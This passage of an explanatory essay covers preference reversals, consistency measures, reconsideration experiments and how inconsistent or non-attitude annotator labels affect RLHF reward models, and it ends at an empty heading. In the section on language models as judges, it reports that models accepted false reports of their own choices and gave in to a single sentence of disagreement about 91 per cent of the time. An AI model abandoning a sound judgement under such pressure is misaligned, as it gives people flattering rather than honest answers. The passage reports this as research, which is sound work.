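In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people can rank the same two gambles one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. Suppose a person is offered either a 90 per cent chance of £10 or a 10 per cent chance of £90, and she chooses the safer gamble. When asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each one, she says £8 for the safer gamble and £11 for the long shot. If her prices measure what the gambles are worth to her, she prefers the long shot, even though she chose the safer gamble.

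This pattern is called a preference reversal. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price, and on the chance of winning it when they choose. Each of her answers may be perfectly stable. An assistant that only asked her to choose would build a different utility function than an assistant that only asked her for prices, and neither would find an inconsistency in its data.

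Answers can also be orderly when their starting point is arbitrary, a pattern that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called "coherent arbitrariness" in 2003. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the idea as people being swayed by arbitrary anchors but still responding consistently to significant changes in price, quantity and quality. One such anchor was people's social security numbers, which affected what they would pay for chocolate and wine.

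Suppose one shopper's number ends in high digits, and she offers £20 for an ordinary bottle of wine and £30 for a better one. Another shopper, whose number ends in low digits, offers £10 and £15. Both offer 50% more for the better wine, and anyone who saw only one shopper's offers would think her consistent. But if different digits would have doubled or halved their offers, the wine probably had no definite value to either of them beforehand. Consistent choices therefore do not prove that a person has a definite want.

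### Consistency scores in large samples

Large experiments can show how consistent people's choices usually are when the options aren't designed to produce inconsistency. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) had 1,182 Dutch adults each make 25 decisions online. In each decision, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them, chosen at random with equal odds. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from decision to decision, so the choices worked like purchases at different prices.

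The average score on Afriat's index was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove the contradictions. People with more education or income scored somewhat higher, and older people scored lower. Households whose financial manager scored one standard deviation higher tended to have 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. This difference barely changed when the researchers accounted for past income and other likely explanations. They interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability that also applies to other parts of life.

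However, a high score does not show that someone has chosen well. A person who puts every point in the left-hand account scores a perfect 1, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay and the left-hand one is often the worse bargain. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the index, which fell to an average of 0.733. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, similarly found that many people with scores near 1 were far from maximizing expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. A designer who fitted that theory to these people's choices could get a precise but meaningless estimate of how they feel about risk.

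Chen and colleagues tested whether the same people are consistent in the laboratory and at the shops, as they should be if consistency is a general ability. They had 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases for 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and invited these customers to make 22 decisions like those in the Dutch experiment. The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a customer's score in one did not predict her score in the other.

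| Scores that Chen and colleagues compared | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling task and supermarket purchases | 1,055 | Close to 0 |
| Gambling task and a task of sharing money with a stranger | 302 | 0.41 |
| Gambling task and a task of buying ham and tomatoes | 302 | 0.31 |
| Sharing task and ham-and-tomatoes task | 302 | 0.25 |
| Different pairs of foods in the supermarket | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
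| Different pairs of years in the supermarket | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

On these figures, a person's consistency seems to depend more on the kind of task than on a general trait. Some of the agreement between the experimental tasks may come from their shared screen layout. Participants who favoured middle options in the gambling task were more than twice as likely as others to do so in the sharing task, though attitudes to risk don't obviously explain how much someone gives to a stranger.

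The near-zero correlation with supermarket scores is weaker evidence against a general ability than it seems. A customer's supermarket score in one pair of years hardly predicts her score in another pair, so we shouldn't expect it to predict much else. The researchers had to treat all meat as one product with an average price and ignore everything else she bought, which probably adds a lot of error. Consistency with gambles may therefore reflect a skill that helps people build wealth, as the Dutch results suggest, and supermarket records may be too rough to show it. But an assistant could not rely on that skill when interpreting someone's grocery orders.

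### Slips, changing wants and missing preferences

There are at least three possible explanations for Nora's two baskets: she may have misread the prices in week 2, had guests in week 1, or had no preference and just taken one. An assistant that believed one basket was a mistake would try to work out which one. If it learned about the guests, it would find out who was coming before it ordered. If she had no preference, it could order whichever basket was cheaper. It cannot tell which explanation is right from her purchases alone.

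Researchers can narrow the possibilities by collecting more data, but each method relies on its own assumptions. Chen and colleagues tested for randomness by shuffling each person's spending shares among her budgets thousands of times and checking whether her real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. By a common statistical standard, 77 per cent of people passed this test in the gambling task, but only 23 per cent passed it with their supermarket purchases. The lower figure may partly reflect changing preferences rather than carelessness, since the same data showed that people's preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, and that preferences also differed between mealtimes and other times of day. Someone who wants fresh vegetables in spring and stew in winter can appear to choose at random if the analysis ignores the season.

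The academic's ranking of meeting places raises the same difficulty. Regenwetter and colleagues invented her, so they know that her ranking depends on her timetable. With a real person, they can show only that some mixture of transitive rankings would fit the choices, not whether the rankings changed for a reason, such as where the person was standing, or because the person's judgement fluctuated. An assistant would need to know which, since it should respect the reason but might do better to average out the fluctuation.

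Missing preferences are especially hard to detect because most of these experiments don't let people say "neither". Tversky's participants had to pick a gamble every time. A person who is indifferent among three options and tosses a fair coin for each pair will produce a cycle one time in four, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. Letting people say they have no preference would help, but it would not distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

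If Nora prefers more to less, indifference alone cannot explain her purchases. Had she been exactly indifferent between the baskets, she should have taken the cheaper one each week and used the extra £3 to buy more of both goods. Her purchases could come from an inability to compare the baskets, because someone who cannot rank two baskets may still be unable to rank them after one has grown slightly. Few people have this difficulty with biscuits, but it is more plausible in a choice between two careers, or in Dana's choice between a calm evening and a clean record.

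### Whether inconsistency costs anything

The usual argument that people ought to be consistent is the money pump, which cost the stamp collector thirty cents. It also applies to Nora's choice of baskets. If her habits persisted and the prices kept alternating, a dealer could buy each basket in a week when it cost £6 and sell it to her in a week when she would pay £9, making £3 each time.

Tversky accepted that transitivity is a compelling principle, but doubted that his participants were irrational. Comparing gambles on every feature takes effort, and a rule that ignores small differences will usually give nearly the same answer for less work. The rule causes trouble only if somebody arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky did in his experiments but few people do outside the laboratory. This defence works well for a shopper in an ordinary shop, but it is weaker if the seller is a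 program that can learn her rule from her past purchases and choose what to offer next.

The argument also does not show that everyone needs a complete ranking. Suppose Nora has job offers as a teacher and as a translator and cannot rank them. Adding £500 a year to the teaching offer does not settle the matter, so she is not merely indifferent. She seems open to a different kind of loss. She could swap the better-paid teaching job for the translating job, then swap that for the teaching job without the extra £500. She has no preference against either swap, but she would end up with the same teaching job for £500 a year less.

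But Nora's preferences don't require her to make both swaps. The stamp collector wants each trade enough to pay for it, while Nora is willing to make each swap or decline it. She can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Once she has turned down teaching at the higher salary, she refuses it at the lower salary, and she still ranks neither career above the other.

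Her decisions then depend on her history as well as her current offers, which some people regard as a defect. An assistant that saw only that she kept the translating job and refused the lower-paid teaching job might wrongly record that she prefers translating.

A deeper objection is that the money pump gives an inconsistent person no basis for choosing which preference to change. The stamp collector can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, which leaves her with the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB, and each would protect her from the dealer equally well. She might even deny that she has lost anything, because she thought every swap was worth more than the ten cents she paid for it. To see the thirty cents she paid in total as a loss, she has to trust her preference for keeping the money over at least one of her preferences about stamps. Most people would do that without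 hesitation, and many do revise their choices when someone points out a cycle. But they need a reason other than consistency to revise one choice rather than another.

Schelling's smoker, who repeatedly puts his cigarettes down the waste disposal and then pays for a new pack, is close to being a real money pump. He could make his choices consistent and save the price of the wasted packs either by giving up smoking for good or by keeping the pack and smoking without regret.

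## Reconsideration experiments: whether people disown their inconsistent choices

The stamp collector could make her preferences consistent by giving up any one of the three, so someone can show her the cycle and ask what she thinks of it. If she says one choice was a mistake, an assistant can ignore it and follow the ranking implied by the other two. If she understands the cycle and stands by all three choices, there may be no consistent ranking to find.

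The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, reversed one of his own preferences and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". He also granted that preferences in an important sense cannot be in error, because they are entirely subjective. Economists have since tested how often other people react to their own inconsistencies as he did.

### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

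Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a choice a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not keep it once she understood the rule and what she had chosen. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants considered six choice axioms, which are rules that theorists expect consistent choices to obey. One was transitivity. Another, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that whoever picks A from A, B and C will also pick A when only A and B are available. Participants saw coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. This decision could affect their pay, because dice determined at the end which decisions counted. A participant who accepted the rule about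 irrelevant alternatives would then pick her favourite of three gambles, and the rule would select the same one for her from a pair that included it. If she declined the rule, she would choose from the pair herself.

People might accept a rule just because an experimenter offers it, or to save effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore mixed in "control" axioms that reversed the real ones. Under the control for transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers C to A. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the controls about 10 per cent.

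In the second stage, people made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had selected because similar choices had led people to break the rules before. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had declined it 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. On one screen, the black gamble offered a 20 per cent chance of $10, the grey a 40 per cent chance of $6, and the white a 20 per cent chance of $7. A participant might have picked black from all three but grey when white was missing, although white is plainly worse than black. She could now change either choice, withdraw her acceptance of the rule, do both, or change nothing. Her revised answers could also determine her pay.

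Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of these 468 conflicts, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict standing in 37 per cent. In the rest, they changed something but usually remained inconsistent. When they resolved a conflict by either changing their choices or giving up the rule, they kept the rule 79 per cent of the time if it was a real axiom, but only 36 per cent if it was a control.

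The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many participants were tired. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost a dollar, people faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33 per cent at the first opportunity to 65 per cent at the last. But a person can also sincerely hold a general rule and want an exception to it. An assistant that received the same two answers again could not distinguish a user who was torn from one who just wanted to stop answering questions.

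### Differences between the rules

The 47 per cent figure combines rules that people treated very differently. Besides the two already described, the experiment tested these four:

- Consistency: make the same choice when the same pair comes up again.
- Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, also prefer a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
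- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both should not change which one you prefer.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data. They objected that the pooled figures gave extra weight to people with many violations and to rules tested by more questions. Dominance alone accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts. They calculated how often each person changed their choices to fit a rule, and compared this with how often they did so for the reversed version of the rule.

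| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left conflict standing | Clearly more correction than for the reversed rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | Yes |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | Yes |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | No |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | No |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | No |
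| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | No |

Bayle and colleagues conclude that people treat violations of only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, as mistakes. They are probably wrong to exclude the consistency rule so firmly, since people restored it in 79 per cent of conflicts. Hardly anyone accepted the reversed version of that rule, so there were only seven conflicts to compare with.

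The conclusion is better supported for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested that rule online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse at the same rate. Those who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

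Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule, compared with 7 per cent of their violations of the opposite rule. The direction agrees with the original result, but participants in the Ohio laboratory had corrected 71 per cent by the same measure. The online participants may not have understood the task well, since 78 per cent accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, which means at least 29 per cent accepted both.

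### Violations that survive an argument

People have a plausible reason to break the independence rule. Suppose Nora prefers a certain £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £40, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of £40 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. The second pair is the same as the first, except that she must win a one-in-four draw before she gets either option. Under the rule, the draw should make no difference to her choice. Nora can answer that she will accept a lower average payout for certainty, which only the first pair offers.

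In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against what they had chosen in problems of this type, and few changed their choices. The study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse returned to the question in 2024 and 2025 with much larger studies. Bayle and colleagues report that violations persisted in those studies too, even after participants had read Savage's argument for the rule.

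Nielsen and Rehbeck's Ohio students accepted independence as an abstract pattern of circles, before they knew of any case in which they would dislike following it. Humphrey and Kruse's participants, by contrast, considered an argument about a choice they had just made, when their reasons for it were still fresh. People may well find a rule more attractive before they see what following it would involve.

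Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who keep violating independence may reject it, or may find it too complicated to recognise when they have broken it. An assistant would need to know which, because a better explanation would help a confused user but only annoy one who rejects the principle. The studies in which people read explicit arguments support the first explanation, although participants may not have understood the arguments they read.

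### Including people who declined the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider a violation only if they had accepted the rule beforehand, which left out the people most likely to break it deliberately. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, included them. Their study also dropped the reversed rules, which might have made the real ones look good by comparison, and called each rule a "choice assistant". Participants reviewed all their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had broken it.

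The researchers also displayed gambles in a way that could give people a reason to break the rules. In this example, the computer draws one number, which determines what both gambles pay:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each gamble has a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. Dominance therefore requires choosing the first. But if the draw falls in the last column, someone who chose the first gamble gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. Someone who hates such regret might knowingly choose the second.

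The main analysis covered 237 students in Bonn and four rules: dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a form of consistency across gambles with the same chances but a different layout. On average, participants accepted the rules 61 per cent of the time, ranging from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person accepted the rule in the end and changed her choices to fit it, and intentional if she rejected the rule in the end and kept breaking it. Of the violations that fitted either definition, about 70 per cent were intentional and the rest were mistakes. Dominance was the exception, with roughly equal numbers of each.

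This seems to reverse the Ohio result, but much of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had declined a rule at the start, the intentional share fell from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance. Their method is also biased towards finding intentional violations, because a student who declined the choice assistant, broke the rule and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, while she counts as having made a mistake only if she revises a choice. Declining the assistant is weak evidence that she rejects the rule, since she may like making her own decisions or expect to follow the rule anyway. Only 29 per cent of the intentional violations involved someone changing her mind about the rule, which is much clearer evidence of a deliberate deviation.

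The display mattered as well. Another 112 students saw each gamble as a plain list of prizes and chances, and none of them violated dominance, compared with 52 per cent of the main group. For the other three rules, most of the clear violations were still intentional. (*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* reports similar findings, but it appears to be an early account of the same experiment, so it adds no independent support.)

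### Retirement choices, reconsidered twice

Small gambles are unlike most things people care about. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. The students saw the same investments described in several ways. One description might show a 50 per cent chance of reaching a second 50 per cent chance, while another might show a single 25 per cent chance.

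If a student's choices differed between two descriptions, she saw both and answered whether it made sense to choose differently. She could change either choice, swap both or keep them. If her choices formed a cycle, she could rank the options or refuse to. Students also answered questions about pairs of choices that already agreed, which tested whether questioning alone would make them change their answers.

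Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, only 1.9 per cent of these checks led to a change, while students made their choices consistent in 46 per cent of the real conflicts. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between descriptions fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of possible cases, and cycles fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. This is good evidence that people don't revise their choices at random, although all the choices were hypothetical and students may still have sensed that consistency was the better answer.

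One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment at 35, and the rate was about 14 per cent at both the beginning and the end. Benjamin and colleagues tested a model in which giving up a sure thing makes people bolder afterwards, but about as many choices became more cautious as became bolder. If the students had a reason for standing by these choices, it was not the same for everyone.

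### The inner rational agent

To judge what is good for people who choose inconsistently, economists often use an approach associated with Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They set aside choices they have reason to distrust, for example because the person misunderstood her options, and treat the rest as evidence of what she values. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call the remaining choices the welfare-relevant domain. If Nora misread the prices in week 2, only her week 1 purchase counts. If she read them correctly both times, both purchases count, and an economist can decline to say which basket is better for her while still ranking any options on which her choices agree.

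Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to a more ambitious idea, that removing a person's errors would reveal consistent preferences. They say economists assume, without evidence, that each fallible person contains an "inner rational agent". Even if this criticism is right, people can still make mistakes, as Fred did when he asked for the wrong box. But the shopper whose offer for wine was influenced by her social security number had no false belief about the wine, and it is unclear what offer would remain if that influence were removed.

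According to Benjamin and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists can usefully attribute stable preferences to a person without supposing that they really exist inside her. The attribution is an account of what matters most to her, which she can affirm or dispute. Reconsideration experiments give people a chance to do that.

Some results fit the idea that people have stable preferences beneath their errors. When the Cornell students changed their choices, their most common reason, given 46 per cent of the time, was that they had made a mistake at first. If they were uncovering preferences they already had, their final choices should also agree more between sessions than their initial ones. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, agreement between sessions was 72.5 per cent for initial choices and 77.7 per cent for final ones. This gain supports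 the idea, but it is small compared with the fall in inconsistency within each session. Much of the time, the students may have just been making their answers consistent with each other, which they might do differently a few weeks later.

Another 38 per cent of the time, students said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count this as support for the rules, reasoning that the students had thought more and come to understand their preferences better. It fits at least as well with the view that the students formed a preference during the experiment. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants similarly said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. A rule can help settle a close decision even if the person had no earlier preference for it to reveal. When students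 refused to rank options that formed a cycle, their most common explanation was that they did not know what they preferred.

People's acceptance of the axioms is weaker evidence for an inner rational agent than it may seem. It shows that they want their choices to be consistent, but this is a desire like any other and can conflict with the desire for certainty or to avoid regret. The evidence is strongest where people readily correct themselves, as they did in Ohio with irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Even there, we can't tell from the number of corrections whether a person would change the same choice next time.

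Low confidence in a choice is not always a reason to discount it. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues found that people who report low confidence often don't think they could have chosen better. They may be unsure whether a gamble will pay off, or nearly indifferent between the options. Researchers can often detect when people misunderstand their options, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone is pursuing the wrong objective. Dana understands what she is ordering at 11 pm, so that order is hard to set aside. If the assistant showed her both requests at breakfast, she would probably disown the order, but at 11 pm she might disown the morning request instead.

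## Training data: whether annotators' answers record preferences

In the reconsideration experiments, people could look at their conflicting choices together and revise them. Annotators who compare chatbot answers for RLHF can rarely do this. They usually judge each pair once, and the reward model learns from those choices. If the task has no "no preference" option, an annotator who has no preference must still pick an answer, and her choice looks the same in the data as a firm preference.

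### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a single score, r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely an annotator is to pick one answer over the other:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options with β set to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2.2 points gives the higher-scoring one a 90 per cent chance. For each comparison in the data, the training program calculates the probability P that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, then adjusts the scores to raise P. It does this by reducing a penalty of −log P, which is 0.97 when P is 38 per cent and 0.11 when P is 90 per cent.

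The formula assumes that every answer has a place on one scale and that only the gap between two answers affects the choice. Developers also usually treat annotators as interchangeable. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the standard assumption that each label is a random draw from a population that prefers A with some probability. If that probability is 60 per cent, six people in ten may firmly prefer A, everyone may lean slightly towards it, or two in ten may prefer it while the other eight toss a coin. The reward model gives A the same score in all three cases.

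Some sets of comparisons fit no scores at all. Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. For each pair the formula requires a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405:

r_A − r_B = 0.405, r_B − r_C = 0.405, r_C − r_A = 0.405

The left-hand sides add up to zero, because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, but the right-hand sides add up to about 1.216. The reward model does best by giving all three answers the same score and predicting 50 per cent for every pair.

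As with the academic's meeting places, such a cycle can arise even if nobody's own ranking is cyclic. If four of fifteen people rank the answers ABC, four BCA, four CAB, and one each CBA, BAC and ACB, then nine people (60 per cent) prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C and nine prefer C to A. Something similar can happen when one language model makes the same choices many times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains the cycles in such data as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

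### Annotators who do not notice a swap

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which they preferred. They then secretly swapped some of the choices and asked people to explain why they had picked a face they had rejected. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

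Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same deception to test annotation. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of their choices, they saw one answer, labelled as their choice, and wrote a justification for it. For four of the 20 pairs, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

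This is good evidence that annotators' explanations are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that they had no preference. Someone can prefer one answer, click on it and forget the wording a few seconds later, just as a diner can choose the better of two similar soups and not notice when the waiter brings the other. Wu's classification of the justifications supports this reading. In 69 cases the participant described features of the answer originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases the justification fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. So where an unnoticed swap left a traceable reason, the reason matched the original choice about 62 per cent of the time. (Language models did most of this classification. Wu checked the results by hand.)

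Some people also notice a swap without objecting to it. Forty per cent of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the trick afterwards without having objected to a single one. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a Singapore repeat of the face experiment, people reported 16.9 per cent of the swaps immediately, but 75 per cent of participants had reported something wrong by the time the researchers had asked whether there had been any problems. Detection also depends on the material. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found that people detected about 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones. Wu's 91 per cent comes from a small sample, one set of texts and a page that hid the rejected answer, so it may not hold for professional annotators who can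 see both answers throughout.

A more direct test is to ask people the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

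Two very different accounts could explain why an annotator agrees with herself 68 per cent of the time, if we ignore ties. She might lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80 per cent of the time, in which case she would pick it twice in 64 per cent of cases and reject it twice in 4 per cent. Or she might have a fixed preference about 36 per cent of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest, where her two answers would match half the time and add another 32 per cent. Every label carries some information about what she prefers in the first account, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, but nearly two-thirds of the labels carry none in the second. Repeating each question once can't distinguish between the accounts. Repeating it many times could, because under the second account she would always answer some pairs the same way and split about evenly on the rest.

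### Language models as judges

Developers can replace human annotators with language models, which are cheaper and don't tire, but the models' choices can also form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7 to 15.3 per cent of the cases it tested, depending on the model. Wu tested fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on false reports of their own choices. Each model picked an answer and explained why, and the next message calmly thanked it for picking the other one. Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time.

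The nine models could correct the mistake by rereading their earlier explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu asked the models to give only their choice in the first message, without an explanation, four became much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7 per cent of the false reports, up from 1.5 per cent. Six models still caught nearly all of them. Detecting the error may therefore show only that a model can find its earlier choice in the conversation, or can judge the two answers again and reach the same result.

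The models did much worse under pressure. When the message described their choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91 per cent of the time. A developer who used these models as judges would avoid the forgetfulness of Wu's participants, but a single sentence of disagreement could reverse the labels.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

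Wu's human experiment made the swaps after participants had chosen, so they put no wrong labels into a dataset and the 91 per cent is not an error rate. To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu took about 161,000 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, reversed some of the labels at random and trained reward models on the result.

Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap in score between the answers annotators chose and those they rejected. For a small reward model, this gap halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong; for a model with over 20 times as many parameters, it halved at about 33 per cent. But the share of new comparisons ranked correctly, which is the usual check on a reward model, hardly changed. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent reversed.

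The formula explains most of this difference. If annotators prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time, A's score is 2.20 higher than B's. Reversing a fifth of the labels reduces A's win rate to 74 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A still scores higher than B, but only by 1.05.

The gaps did not all shrink in proportion. If they had, the same answer would still have come out on top, and the smaller gaps would have done little harm. With only 10 per cent of labels reversed, the small model changed its ranking of about 11 per cent of the test pairs. Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to the same request, and their choices became worse as the share of wrong labels grew. At 50 per cent, when the labels contain no information, the choices were no better than random, even though the reward model gave them higher scores the more answers it had to choose from.

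Missing preferences would have to be common to do as much damage as Wu's reversals. An annotator who chooses at random still picks the better answer half the time, so about a third of all labels would have to be random before 16 per cent were wrong. That is possible, given the retest results. Wu also notes that Anthropic's data contained errors before the experiment added more, so the true thresholds are uncertain.

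### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question at different times gave nearly unrelated answers. Such an answer is a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data contains many of them, and that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences before working out how to combine them. They arrange answers by how much they reveal about a person's values, and illustrate each type with someone who rated the same chatbot reply more than once on a 100-point scale:

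| Type of answer | The reply | The same person's ratings | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no view to report | A friendly greeting in response to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Measurement artifact: the task went wrong | An exact repetition of the user's question | 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Constructed preference: formed while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
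| Genuine preference, though not yet settled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Researchers can test what an answer records by repeating the question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or asking several questions about the same value. Low agreement over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. These tests can't detect annotators who each use a word consistently but mean different things by it. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every test while answering different questions.

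Ghafouri and colleagues call it "too strong a conclusion" to say that annotators never have genuine preferences. They say genuine preferences tend to be stable over time and across changes of wording, predict what people do, and fit with their related attitudes. They expect preferences in many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, to meet this standard. They are more worried about questions of harm, politics and emotional support, where people are more likely to make up their minds on the spot.

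Someone can fail the first test and still have real preferences. Dana fails it because her answer about cigarettes changes between breakfast and 11 pm, but both wants are real, and each predicts what she does at that hour. An annotator's second answer can likewise differ from her first because her circumstances have changed. Passing the tests doesn't prove that she had a preference before she was asked, either, since people whose offers for wine depended on arbitrary digits still made orderly offers.

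The researchers also had to use their own judgement to sort the answers. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they examined 44 cases where someone had given the same reply ratings at least 15 points apart. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. But they called an answer a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine what preference anyone could have about the content. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of a greeting was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from how they defined the category. The person who rated the greeting may have been comparing it with other replies she had just seen. And because the researchers chose only inconsistent ratings, the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are.

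PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful it would be to answer requests, gives a better idea of how often wording matters. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Most people were more consistent, and across three pairs of equivalent requests, 71 per cent of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart.

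### Removing inconsistent annotators

Annotators' inconsistency did not average out in PluriHarms, which makes it matter more. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

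The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. The 18.6 per cent figure is for small panels, and in the appendix Ghafouri and colleagues describe sampling five annotators per request. They report there that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panel came from the more consistent half of annotators and for 11 when it came from the less consistent half, but they do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. They also do not report how many verdicts would change if they removed the same number of annotators at random.

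Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency may also capture something other than missing preferences. An annotator who rates every request about self-harm 100 is perfectly consistent by this measure, while one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions looks less consistent because their ratings vary more within the theme. Removing the second annotator would make the data tidier and the verdicts stricter, but would discard a careful judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether such filtering produces better reward models is an open question.

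### Repairing the labels

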